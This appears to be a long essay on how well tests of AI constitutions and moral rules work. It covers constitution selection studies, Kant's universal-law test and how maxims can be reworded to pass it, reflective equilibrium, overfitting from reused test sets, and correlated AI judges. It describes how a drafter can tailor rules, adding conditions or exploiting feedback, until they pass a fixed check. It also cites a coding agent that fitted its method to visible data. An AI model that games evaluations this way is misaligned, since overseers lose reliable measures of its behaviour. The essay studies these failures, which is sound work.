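Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, had the model Llama-3-8B apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations with recorded human choices. The principles came from earlier AI constitutions, public consultation and psychology. On average, the model made the same choice as the person 57.8% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 62.5%, with a principle about close caregiving, and was 51.3% with one about caution with medical advice.

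A good principle can score low here because the model had to pick an answer even when the principle was irrelevant. If a principle matters in 5% of conversations and is right in all of those, but is right only half the time in the rest, it scores just 52.5%. Findeis and colleagues' 10% rule would discard the same principle. Both kinds of scoring work against rules for rare but serious situations.

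To shorten a constitution, Kyrychenko and colleagues used a method that doesn't require human choices. Their program links principles that tend to pick the same answers, which makes groups of related principles visible. It then removes near-duplicates and keeps principles that have strong links and stay in the same group when the program repeats the analysis on resampled data. This reduced Anthropic's 58 principles to 15. They trained one model with each list and compared both with the model they had started from:

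| Benchmark | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Needless refusals (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Handling requests for misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Removing the 43 principles made little difference on these benchmarks or improved results slightly. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on 15 principles chosen at random, so it doesn't establish that the method chose well. The method measures how principles relate to one another, so a harmful principle could meet all its conditions.

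Principles about ethics, freedoms and rights matched human choices best, but the trained models often followed them less well than the starting model did. When Llama-3-8B compared answers by a principle about universal equality, it chose the 15-principle model's answer only 25% of the time. It chose that model's answer 63% of the time when using the principle about medical caution, which had barely predicted human choices.

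### Choosing a constitution for each model

If the same text affects models differently, a deployer can test several constitutions on each model and keep the best. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with ten language models and 400 clinical dilemmas. Each model answered with no constitution, with principles from the American Medical Association (AMA), with World Health Organization (WHO) guidance, and with a short safety prompt. The other nine models rated each answer from 0 to 2 on respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The test used people's choices only to check these judges. On 100 answers, the judges' combined ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings of three human annotators.

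The WHO guidance gave the best overall score for eight of the ten models, but lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25. To prevent such drops, Yang and colleagues added a "do no harm" gate, which rejects any constitution that lowers any of the four ratings by more than 0.1 compared with having no constitution. From the rest, the program picks the one rated highest on the principle the deployer considers most important.

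| Constitution used | Average overall score | Score of the worst-off model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66 | 1.52 |
| AMA principles | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| WHO guidance | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| Safety prompt | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| Chosen for each model, with the gate | 1.77 | 1.67 |

The gain came from choosing a constitution separately for each model, not from the gate. The highest-scoring constitution for each model was already within the limit, so the last row would be the same if the deployer had picked by score alone.

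The gate also protects only against harms that appear in the test. Yang and colleagues' second set of 400 questions covers medical ethics more generally. On that set, all the constitutions pass the gate for Llama-3-8B, and the WHO guidance and the safety prompt tie for the best rating on avoiding harm. A deployer who tested only on those questions and cared most about avoiding harm would choose one of the two. But on the clinical dilemmas, both break the limit, and the WHO guidance lowers the rating for avoiding harm from 1.67 to 1.32.

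Testing every constitution on 400 dilemmas is expensive, so Yang and colleagues checked whether fewer would do:

| Dilemmas used | Same choice as with all 400, by overall score | Largest loss in overall score | Same choice, by justice | Largest loss in justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 0.099 | 78% | 0.217 |
| 30 | 89% | 0.018 | 92% | 0.028 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 97% | 0.007 |

Thirty dilemmas are therefore nearly enough to choose among these four constitutions. When using 30 led to a different choice than using all 400, the two constitutions usually had almost the same score. But this agreement is evidence only about sampling error, not about harms that none of the 400 dilemmas cover.

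### Do recorded choices reflect what people value?

Even a constitution that predicts choices perfectly inherits any flaws in those choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded judgements do not express a settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political questions months apart.

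PRISM contains similar cases. One person rated the same greeting from an AI model at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When people rated nearly identical exchanges twice, the two scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 29% of the comparisons, the same person's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 15 points.

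These are ratings, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI uses choices between two answers. Choices could be more consistent than ratings, because someone who rates an answer at 87 one day and 54 the next might prefer it to the other answer both times.

Randomness alone is also unlikely to explain the constitutions' low accuracy. If a fifth of all choices were coin tosses, a perfect constitution would still match 90% of them. For 65.5% to be the best possible result, about 69% of the choices would have to be coin tosses.

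Inconsistency can also push results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. A drafter who screened principles against those verdicts could keep different ones depending on whose ratings counted. The consistent raters aren't necessarily right, though. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average, so arithmetic may explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve models trained on the data.

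People can also make the same mistake consistently. Findeis and colleagues cite studies in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones. Asking the same annotators again would not reveal this bias, and a principle that rewarded assertiveness would pass the filter because it correctly predicted their choices.

### Starting from people's reasons

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, use what people write as well as what they choose. In one example, a user types the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one. A language model might infer from the choice alone that people want more detail. But the annotator wrote that the shorter answer sounded dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English.

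*Democratic ICAI* (2026) collects competing explanations for a choice from a debate between personas, to capture more of the reasoning behind it. These explanations are still guesses, whereas Bell and colleagues have the annotator's own account.

The program draws half of its constitution from written reasons and half from PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave in general. The general statements cover concerns that seldom arise in ordinary use, such as privacy and harmful content, so they help with the rare but serious cases that a filter based on everyday choices tends to miss.

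Written reasons change which principles the program proposes, but recorded choices still determine which survive. The program divides a principle's correct votes by its relevant votes plus nine, so a principle that is right on two out of two pairs scores 18%, while one that is right on 70 out of 100 scores 64%. This prevents narrow principles from winning by luck, but it would not stop the bullet-point principle. For the general statements, the program has no choices to compare, so it ranks groups of statements by how similar they are within each group. Bell and colleagues warn that neither score measures public support.

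Fifty-one people compared a ten-principle constitution made this way with one from Inverse Constitutional AI. For personal use, 41 preferred the new one and 10 preferred the one from Inverse Constitutional AI, which dealt almost entirely with clarity, detail and politeness and contained nothing about harm or bias.

When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, the advantage disappeared. Most differences were not statistically significant, and the Inverse Constitutional AI principles scored higher on fairness, at 4.33 against 4.08 out of 5. A principle like "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" is hard to object to by itself. People could see what the list lacked only when they read it as a whole, so a filter that scores principles separately would not detect what is missing.

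Bell and colleagues then trained a model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They classified the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the Inverse Constitutional AI model's answers and 11% of the other model's. This is evidence of a false pass, since principles that predicted everyday choices gave worse results on dangerous requests. The comparison doesn't show how much the written reasons helped, because the better constitution also included the general statements. Those statements were meant to supply the missing concerns about safety, so they probably account for much of the difference.

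## Can a rule pass a fixed moral test by being reworded?

Filters based on simulated societies or recorded choices depend on data, which may be too scarce or too noisy. In 1785 Immanuel Kant proposed a test that needs only reasoning, so when it passes a bad rule, the cause cannot be an unlucky sample. Either the test measures the wrong thing, or somebody has described an act in a way that hides what is wrong with it.

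### Kant's test, step by step

Kant's formula of universal law applies to maxims. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* gives its general form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E the purpose. Following reconstructions by Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, the entry divides the test into four steps:

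1. State the maxim behind the act you have in mind.
2. Imagine it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances has to act in the same way.
3. Check whether you can conceive of acting on your maxim in that world.
4. If you can, check whether you could rationally will to act on it there.

Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone in need of money did this, and everyone knew it, nobody would believe such promises and promising could not exist. Yet his plan works only if the lender believes him. He would have to conceive of a world that both has promises and has none, so his maxim fails at step 3, and he must never act on it.

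A maxim of never helping anyone passes step 3, since a world without help is conceivable. It fails at step 4, because a man who willed such a world would give up help that he will want himself. Failure at this step leads to a looser duty, to help others sometimes and to some extent.

The argument must not rely on the premise that lying is wrong. Parfit (2004) points out in *What We Could Rationally Will* that it would be pointless to call an act wrong because nobody could will it universally if the reason nobody could will it universally is that it is wrong.

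Parfit thinks the test works best when many people could act on the maxim, each act has similar effects, and the burdens fall roughly equally on everyone. Overfishing is an example. One boat's extra catch may not noticeably harm anyone, so a rule against harming others does not clearly forbid it. But no fisher could rationally will that every boat take extra fish, because the fishery would collapse for them too.

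### Adding conditions until the maxim passes

The lying promise fails because so many people need money. A borrower might therefore try a narrower maxim. The Kant scholar Allen Wood discusses the maxim of making a lying promise on Tuesday 21 August to a person named Hildreth Milton Flitcraft. Hardly anyone could ever act on this maxim, and promising would survive even if everyone who could act on it did. When the maxim of a wrong act passes the test, philosophers call the act a "false positive" (a false pass).

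One answer is that the narrow maxim fails because everybody in the imagined world, including Flitcraft, knows it as a law of nature, so he would refuse to lend on that date. This works when the victim can tell that the conditions hold, but a borrower can choose conditions that no lender can see. Suppose his maxim is to make lying promises when he needs money, has a scar on his left knee, once broke an arm and had a baker for a grandfather. If each of the last three conditions is true of one borrower in ten, independently of the others, all three are true of one in a thousand. Lenders who know the law might still lend, since they would lose only one loan in a thousand and could not tell which.

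The borrower does not need to know in advance which conditions will work, because he can add them one at a time and repeat the test after each until his maxim passes. A drafter can edit a failed norm in the same way. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The search is almost certain to succeed, because each new condition reduces the number of people who could act on the maxim and he can add as many as he likes, although none of them makes any difference to the lender he cheats.

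Parfit later gave his own example in *On What Matters*, and the blog post *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes it. A thief's maxim is to steal wallets from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries while reading the last page of Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief could will that everyone act on this maxim, since probably nobody else would ever get the chance. Parfit calls this the rarity objection.

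The more general problem is that any act has many true descriptions. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's complaint that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations" about what may go into a maxim. If one passing description is enough to make an act permissible, almost anything is permissible, because the agent can keep looking for a description that passes. Requiring every true description to pass would rule out almost everything, because harmless acts also have descriptions that fail.

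### Harmless maxims that fail

Suppose a collector's maxim is to buy clockwork trains and never sell any. If everyone followed it, including shopkeepers, nobody could buy a train, so the maxim fails Kant's test even though the hobby is harmless. Defenders of Kant reply that the collector should test buying trains and not selling them as separate maxims, and each passes. But splitting a maxim is also a way of rewording it, and it lets harmful combinations pass too. "Drink at parties" and "drive home from parties" each pass, although someone who does both at the same party may kill someone.

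Parfit gives many more of these false negatives. If everyone followed the maxim "Never take the first slice", nobody would eat any cake. If everyone stayed childless to devote themselves to humanity's future, humanity would die out. Neither result shows that acting on the maxim is wrong.

Parfit's most serious case is a German civilian who lies to the police during the Second World War to help Jews escape. The lie works because the police expect most people to tell them the truth. If everyone believed such lies permissible, the police would stop believing civilians and nobody could save a life this way. Parfit reads step 3 as condemning maxims that nobody could act on successfully if everyone accepted them or thought them permissible. On that reading, the life-saving lie fails for the same reason as the lying promise, since the two differ only in purpose, which doesn't matter at this step.

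This is a validity error. On this reading, step 3 detects acts that succeed only because other people refrain from them, and such acts are sometimes wrong and sometimes admirable. It also misses some of the worst acts even when their maxims haven't been reworded. If everyone killed whenever it benefited them, some killings would still succeed, so the maxim "Kill others whenever that would benefit me" passes step 3 and only step 4 can reject it.

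### Counting only the maxim really acted on

O'Neill looks for a solution in the agent's maxims, ends and intentions. She defines a maxim as the underlying principle that guides a person's more specific intentions. The Berkley Center's *Barbara Herman's Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* quotes a similar definition from Herman, another Kant scholar, who describes maxims as the principles "on which agents in fact act". The test therefore applies to the principle that actually moves the borrower, whatever sentence he writes.

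A simple check is to ask what the borrower would have done in slightly different circumstances. If he would also have lied to a lender called Smith, or on 22 August, then the name and the date are not part of his maxim. His real maxim is the original one, which fails the test. He can't pass by rewording it, because new words don't change the principle he acts on.

It does not deal with someone who really has a narrow maxim. Parfit's example is a whimsical kleptomaniac who would steal only from women dressed in white who are eating strawberries. Some Kantians reply that maxims are general policies and that nobody has one so specific. They may be right about a maxim this odd, but people often excuse a wrong by telling themselves that it is just this once.

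Counting only the maxim a person really acts on also makes the false negatives worse. Parfit imagines an egoist whose only maxim is to do whatever is best for himself. The egoist could not rationally will that everyone be an egoist, since he would suffer from the egoism of others. His maxim therefore fails, and by Kant's test everything he does on it is wrong, even saving a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Parfit's other example is Kant himself, who could not rationally will that nobody ever lie, even to stop a murderer from finding a victim. If Kant acted on the maxim "Never lie", the test implies that he acted wrongly whenever he told the truth. Parfit calls such maxims mixed because acting on them is sometimes wrong and sometimes right, whereas under Kant's test it is always wrong to act on a maxim that fails.

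The reply is harder to apply to a norm that someone drafts for others to follow. Nobody has acted on it yet, so there is no real maxim to find. The nearest equivalent is to ask whether the drafter would keep a condition if the norm could pass without it.

### Deciding in advance which features matter

Another way to stop the search is to restrict what a maxim may contain. *Formulating Maxims* proposes a rule that excludes specifics such as names, dates and times. This stops the easiest rewordings, such as those that mention Flitcraft or 21 August, but not those that mention the scar, the broken arm or the baker. A borrower can also get around the rule by replacing almost any name with a description that fits only one person.

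Herman's solution in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* goes further. She argues that people need to know which features of a situation call for moral attention before they can use the test. She calls this knowledge "rules of moral salience", which people learn through moral education rather than derive from the test. Vaccarino Bremner describes the underlying difficulty, which is that the test can judge a maxim only after somebody has selected the relevant features and formulated it.

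Parfit also relies on relevance in *On What Matters*. He replaces the thief's maxim with the morally relevant description of the act. This may be stealing from someone no richer than oneself, merely for amusement. That description leaves out the white dress and the strawberries, and the thief could not rationally will that everyone steal in this way.

*Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* objects that this is circular. Parfit does not let an act's wrongness count as a reason within the test, yet he relies on a prior decision about which of the act's features are morally relevant. That decision would have to come from some other moral theory, so the test could not be the foundation of morality. A reader of the post replied that Kantians can treat some of these decisions as basic. They already do so with the idea that nobody may make an exception of themselves, and the reader expected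 the irrelevance of dress colour to come from the same source.

The objection is strongest against Kant's claim to have found the supreme principle of morality. Someone who wants only a useful check on proposed rules can accept relevance rules that come from outside the test. But then those rules, more than the test itself, exclude tailored maxims, and a mistake in them carries over into the verdict. For example, a hotel owner who grew up under segregation may have learned that a guest's race is relevant to whether he should offer a room.

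Herman connects the rules of salience to respect for persons, which gives us a basis for criticising what the hotel owner learned. Parfit accepts that we should respect everyone as a rational being but finds the idea too vague to settle hard questions. Kant thought lying to a would-be murderer violated the liar's own dignity, but few people now agree.

### Changing who has to agree

The hotel owner's case raises a further problem, which Parfit calls the impartiality objection. Kant's test requires you to consider what would happen if everyone did the same thing to others, but not what it would be like if they did it to you. The owner could rationally will that every hotel exclude black guests, because every hotel in his area already does and he will never be one of those guests. Rich people who give nothing to the poor could also will that all rich people give nothing. Rewording their rule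 as "give nothing to people in the opposite financial position" does not help, because the rich would lose nothing if the poor gave them nothing.

A drafter who wants a rule to pass the test could exploit this more easily than rarity. The rule only has to burden people whose position the drafter will never share, and it can do that without mentioning strawberries or scars.

Parfit considers three repairs:

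| Proposed by | What the agent has to consider |
|---|---|
| Thomas Nagel | What the agent could will if he were going to be in everyone's position |
| John Rawls | What the agent could will without knowing who he is or what his circumstances are |
| Thomas Scanlon | What everyone, and not just the agent, could will |

All three philosophers offered these as readings of Kant. Parfit accepts that they avoid the objection but rejects them as readings, because Kant stated the formula nearly twenty times and never referred to what everyone could will. In *On What Matters*, Parfit builds on Scanlon's version. Under his "Kantian Contractualist Formula", everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Parfit (2017) argues that Kant's formula "can be made to work" if we drop maxims in the sense of policies and widen the test to what everyone could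 will.

If the test applies to what a person intentionally does instead of to their policies, it can handle the cases of the egoist and Kant's truth-telling. Saving a child then passes the test, whatever the rescuer's general outlook. Requiring everyone's agreement rules out the segregated hotel, because the excluded guests have no good reason to accept it.

This second change should also rule out many tailored maxims, although Parfit deals with rarity separately. Flitcraft could not rationally will a principle that allows people to cheat him on 21 August. The scarred borrower would cheat only a few lenders, but Parfit assumes that people know the relevant facts, so each of those lenders would know they were among the victims. Adding conditions makes victims rarer, but under the revised test a principle fails if even one victim has good reason to refuse it.

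But the revised test depends on what people can rationally accept, and philosophers disagree about that. Parfit illustrates this with a related principle, that we may treat people only in ways to which they could rationally consent. Suppose that after an earthquake, rescuers can save either one person's life or another person's leg. If it is rational to choose only what is best for oneself, the second person could not rationally consent to losing the leg, so saving the life would be wrong. Parfit holds that people can also have enough reason to accept a loss for someone else's sake, and on that view saving the life satisfies the principle. Two people can therefore apply the same wording to the same case and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake in reasoning.

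### Reflective equilibrium: letting the judgments change too

Parfit's method is an alternative to a fixed test. He was more confident that the German civilian acted rightly than he was in Kant's formula, so he changed the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this mutual adjustment of principles and judgments as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium, and Norman Daniels developed it further.

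Reflective equilibrium begins with considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. Suppose someone judges that lying to a lender for money is wrong, that lying to a murderer to save his victim is right, and that flattering a customer to make a sale is harmless. "Never lie" conflicts with the second judgment, so she replaces it with "Do not deceive people for your own gain". The new principle conflicts with the third judgment, but after thinking about how flattery affects the customer, she may decide the judgment was wrong and keep the principle. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes a passage in which Rawls expects people to revise their judgments in this way when a principle is appealing enough.

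In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to her initial judgments with only minor corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about things like human psychology or the role of morality. Any of these can lead her to revise a judgment, and she can also revise the theories.

A rule with an exception for cheating Flitcraft does badly here because it conflicts with her judgment that cheating him is wrong, and nothing else she believes supports the exception. A rule that fits all her judgments only because it lists them one by one is harder to exclude. Daniels therefore requires background theories to support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgments it fits. He compares this to how scientists distinguish a law from an accidental pattern by checking whether the pattern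 agrees with related theories.

The encyclopedia gives an example of what this requirement excludes. Someone judges that nobody should be very badly off and adopts that as a principle. She then claims that two theories further support it: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she believes the second theory only because of her original judgment, it adds no support.

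Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nothing in this process connects the result to the truth. People begin with judgments they happen to believe, and making those judgments consistent may produce only a coherent fiction. Someone unshakeably convinced that random killing is a duty could make all their other beliefs consistent with it.

Defenders reply that the objection applies more to the narrow version than to the wide one. A person who has considered rival principles and the arguments against her own usually has a more credible view than someone whose opinions are few, contradictory and untested. Defenders also compare the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose unreasonable findings do not discredit scientific procedure. Excluding bad judgments at the start would also require a criterion, which might conflict with the theories the person would accept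 after reflection.

The reply supports the modest claim that wide reflection improves most people's views. It does not show that the resulting views are true, and some defenders do not claim that they are. Scanlon holds that someone can complete the process conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. Rawls called the method "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. The comparison with science also has a weakness. Experiments can contradict a scientist's convictions whether or not the scientist changes their mind, but in reflective equilibrium an argument has no effect until it persuades the person reflecting.

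Wording can also influence the judgments themselves. In a 2015 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers judged cases differently depending on their order and framing. Neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders answer that this finding can become one of the background theories, so that people who know about the effect can correct for it. For example, someone could consider the same case in two wordings and give less weight to a judgment that changes between them.

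## How much do extra test cases and different kinds of test help?

A drafter who doubts a test can add more cases of the same kind or add a different kind of test. More cases reduce sampling error but not validity error. If the drafter keeps rewriting norms in response to their scores, sampling error falls by less than the usual margins of error suggest. A different kind of test can reduce validity error, but only if it detects faults that the existing tests miss.

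### How accurate is a score from 400 cases?

Suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no cases from a large stock, and a norm set's score is the share of them on which it gives the same verdict as a panel of people. The sampling error is the gap between this score and the share it would get on the whole stock. For k norm sets written before anyone has seen a score, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality:

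chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With n = 400 cases and a 5% chance of error, the margin ε is 6.8 percentage points for a single norm set and 11.5 points for the best of 1,000. For the best of a million it is only 14.8 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of k. Quadrupling the number of cases halves each margin.

### What changes when the drafter sees the scores

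This limit fails once the drafter uses earlier scores to write later norm sets, because the norm sets then depend on the particular cases in the test. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this. Applied to norms, it has three steps:

1. Write k norm sets that decide every case by something as arbitrary as a coin toss.
2. Test them all and keep those that score at least 50%.
3. Write a combined norm set that gives, on each case, the verdict most of the kept ones give.

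All of these norm sets, including the combined one, are right on only half of new cases. On the 400 reused cases, their scores look better than that:

| Norm sets tested | Best single score | Score of the combined norm set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 61% |
| 400 | 57% | 71% |
| 1,600 | 58% | 87% |

A norm set that scores above 50% by luck has about a 52% chance of being right on any one of the 400 cases. A majority vote of k such sets adds up these small advantages. The total advantage grows in proportion to k, while the random scatter grows only with √k, so the advantage relative to the scatter grows roughly with √k. Each set's advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, so the error is on the order of √(k/n) until the score approaches 100%.

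In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) got a similar result without any attack. They generated 10,000 variables unrelated to the outcome and split the records into two halves of 10,000. A simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the outcome in the same direction in both halves, then combined the strongest 500 into one prediction rule. The rule appeared to be over 63% accurate on the half reserved for checking, although no rule could do better than 50%. About one useless variable in twenty passes both checks by luck, or roughly 500 in all. A drafter makes the same mistake by screening clauses one at a time, combining those that pass into a constitution and scoring it on the same cases.

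### Reserving cases and limiting feedback

The simplest remedy is to set aside 400 cases until the search is over. The winner is then a single norm set that nobody fitted to those cases, so the 6.8-point margin applies no matter how the drafter found it. This works only once, because a drafter who revises the winner after it does badly is using the reserved cases to guide the search.

Testing every candidate on fresh cases avoids this problem but requires far more of them. Keeping the 11.5-point margin for 1,000 successive norm sets takes 400 new cases per set, or 400,000 in total, according to a formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019).

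A drafter can also reuse the cases but receive less information about them. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the tester announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout method uses one open set of cases and one hidden set. If a candidate's scores on the two are close, the drafter gets only the score on the open set. If they are far apart, the drafter gets the hidden score with random noise added. The method allows only a limited number of these corrections.

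Less feedback helps because the drafter bases each new norm set on the answers so far, so fewer possible answers mean fewer possible norm sets. Suppose the drafter learns only whether each of 1,000 norm sets beat the best so far, and the answer is yes at most five times. The possible sequences of answers could then lead to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ norm sets. Substituting that number for k in Hoeffding's limit gives a margin of 22 points. With full scores, the attack described above could produce an error of about 31 points from the same number of tests.

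A simulation that generates new random events for every run avoids the problem because it has no fixed list of cases to learn. The problem is worst for tests that reuse a small, fixed set of cases, such as a few dozen dilemmas or recorded choices.

### How much does reuse distort scores in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where researchers test thousands of programs on the same public data. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, gave Blum and Hardt the entries from a contest to predict photo quality. It had scored 1,785 entries on the same 3,600 cases during the contest and kept another 8,400 cases for the final ranking. The leading entries did slightly worse on the reused cases than on the 8,400 kept for the end, a difference that chance could explain. By comparison, a deliberate attack with that many entries could inflate a yes-or-no score by about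 15 points.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a later study of a hundred Kaggle competitions, which also found little overfitting to the particular test cases. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives one reason in its title. When programs make mostly the same mistakes, their designers have fewer independent chances to be lucky than the number of entries suggests. Another reason, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it.

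Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure how much picking a model by its test score raises that score. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings. They picked one version by its score on the test cases and one by its score on separate cases, then compared the two on the test cases. On two of the tasks, picking by test score gave no advantage in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same version. The average advantage was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

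That result is less reassuring for norm searches than it looks. Fregonara and colleagues drew the 30 settings at random, so no version depended on an earlier score. They measured the error from selecting from a finished list, which grows slowly, rather than the error from rewriting in response to feedback.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a search that did use feedback. A coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent saw its prediction error on six models and revised its method accordingly. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is limited evidence, but the agent had clearly fitted its method to the six models rather than to the general problem.

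*AIRA_2* (2026) reports a loss from reusing validation scores in machine-learning competitions entered by AI agents. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score, instead of the validation score that had guided the search, would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 points. This overstates the loss, since choosing by test score also favors entries that were lucky on the test.

Searches over norms are often more like the coding agent's search than Kaggle's. A language model rewrites the candidates after seeing results, and the test may have only 16 items or 65 recorded choices. Such a search can still work, as it did for Clifford and colleagues' rewritten principles, but they could tell only because they had set aside new pairs to check the result.

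### Extra cases do not correct a wrong measure

Suppose a norm set agrees with the panel on 75% of all cases, but the panel favours confident wording, and fairer judges would agree with the norm set on only 60%. The score will probably fall within 6.8 points of 75% with 400 test cases, and within 0.7 points with 40,000. The extra cases make the drafter much more certain of the panel's rate of agreement, but that rate is still 15 points higher than the fairer judges' rate.

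Over several generations, extra cases help the norm sets improve faster, but also adapt faster to the test's mistakes. In the earlier breeding example, enough cases to remove the luck would raise the gain per generation from 0.88 to 1.24 for both worth and test-fitting.

### Different tests with a shared blind spot

A drafter can use several tests that measure different things, such as a simulated society, a panel of people and a check by a lawyer. If their mistakes were independent, bad norm sets would soon run out. But there may be a kind of bad norm that none of the tests detects. Let s be the share of bad norm sets in this shared blind spot, and let f be the share of the other bad ones that passes any single test. If a norm set has to pass all k tests, the share of bad ones that survives is

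s + (1 − s)f^k

This example has 100 good norm sets and 900 bad ones, with s = 2% and f = 10%. Each test passes 90% of the good ones, independently of the other tests.

| Tests | Good survivors | Bad survivors | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 106 | 46% |
| 2 | 81 | 27 | 75% |
| 3 | 73 | 19 | 79% |
| 4 | 66 | 18 | 78% |

Another test raises the share of survivors that are good only if it removes a larger fraction of the bad norm sets than of the good ones. The third test removes 30% of the remaining bad sets and 10% of the good ones. The fourth also removes 10% of the good sets, but only 4% of the bad ones, because 18 of the 19 remaining bad sets are in the blind spot. Even if the tests never rejected a good set, those 18 would keep the share from rising above 100 out of 118, or 85%.

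Reducing the blind spot therefore matters more than making each test stricter. If three tests each pass only 5% of the detectable bad norm sets rather than 10%, the share of survivors that are good rises from 79% to 80%. If the drafter instead replaces one of the three tests with one that catches half the blind spot, that share rises to about 88%.

Copying the survivors makes the problem worse. After three tests, about 95% of the bad survivors are in the blind spot, up from 2% of the bad norm sets at the start. If their copies keep the fault, the same three tests will remove hardly any bad norm sets from the next generation.

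### Coverage and correlated questions in Eicher's simulation

Eicher varied the test questions in the simulation of beliefs that have a signal and a true value. Coverage is the share of all beliefs that at least one question activates. Two questions are correlated if they tend to activate the same beliefs to a similar degree.

Compared with the baseline, wider coverage raised the final score by only 0.005, which chance could explain (p = 0.470). Correlated questions raised it by 0.137 (p < 0.001), and the population quickly settled on the same beliefs.

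Coverage has a small effect because of how the simulation works. The answer to a question depends only on a belief's signal, and a deceptive belief has the same positive signal whichever question activates it. No question can expose such a belief, so asking about more beliefs is like adding cases of the same kind. It can reduce sampling error but not the blind spot. The result is therefore weak evidence about tests that cover new kinds of harm.

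Correlated questions probably raised the score because they made the test narrower. In the simplest version of the simulation, the standard deviation between models is 0.14 for an average over 50 beliefs and 0.32 for an average over ten. The best of 300 models will therefore score much higher on the narrower test, and the larger differences between scores also let one lineage take over sooner. If scores jump after the questions change, the drafter should check whether the new questions repeat one another.

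### Do AI judges share blind spots?

Language models are a cheap source of extra tests, and a drafter might ask ten of them to judge each norm set. Researchers measure how much such a panel adds by the correlation between the judges' errors. If the average correlation is ρ, the average of n judges is about as noisy as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.4 limits any panel to the equivalent of 2.5 independent judges.

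In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the same formula to a panel that checks product labels.

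| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 5 open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 3 leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If the items were bad norms, s would be about 5%. People may also disagree on some of these items, making a "wrong" answer only a minority reading, but Kohli found that difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall.

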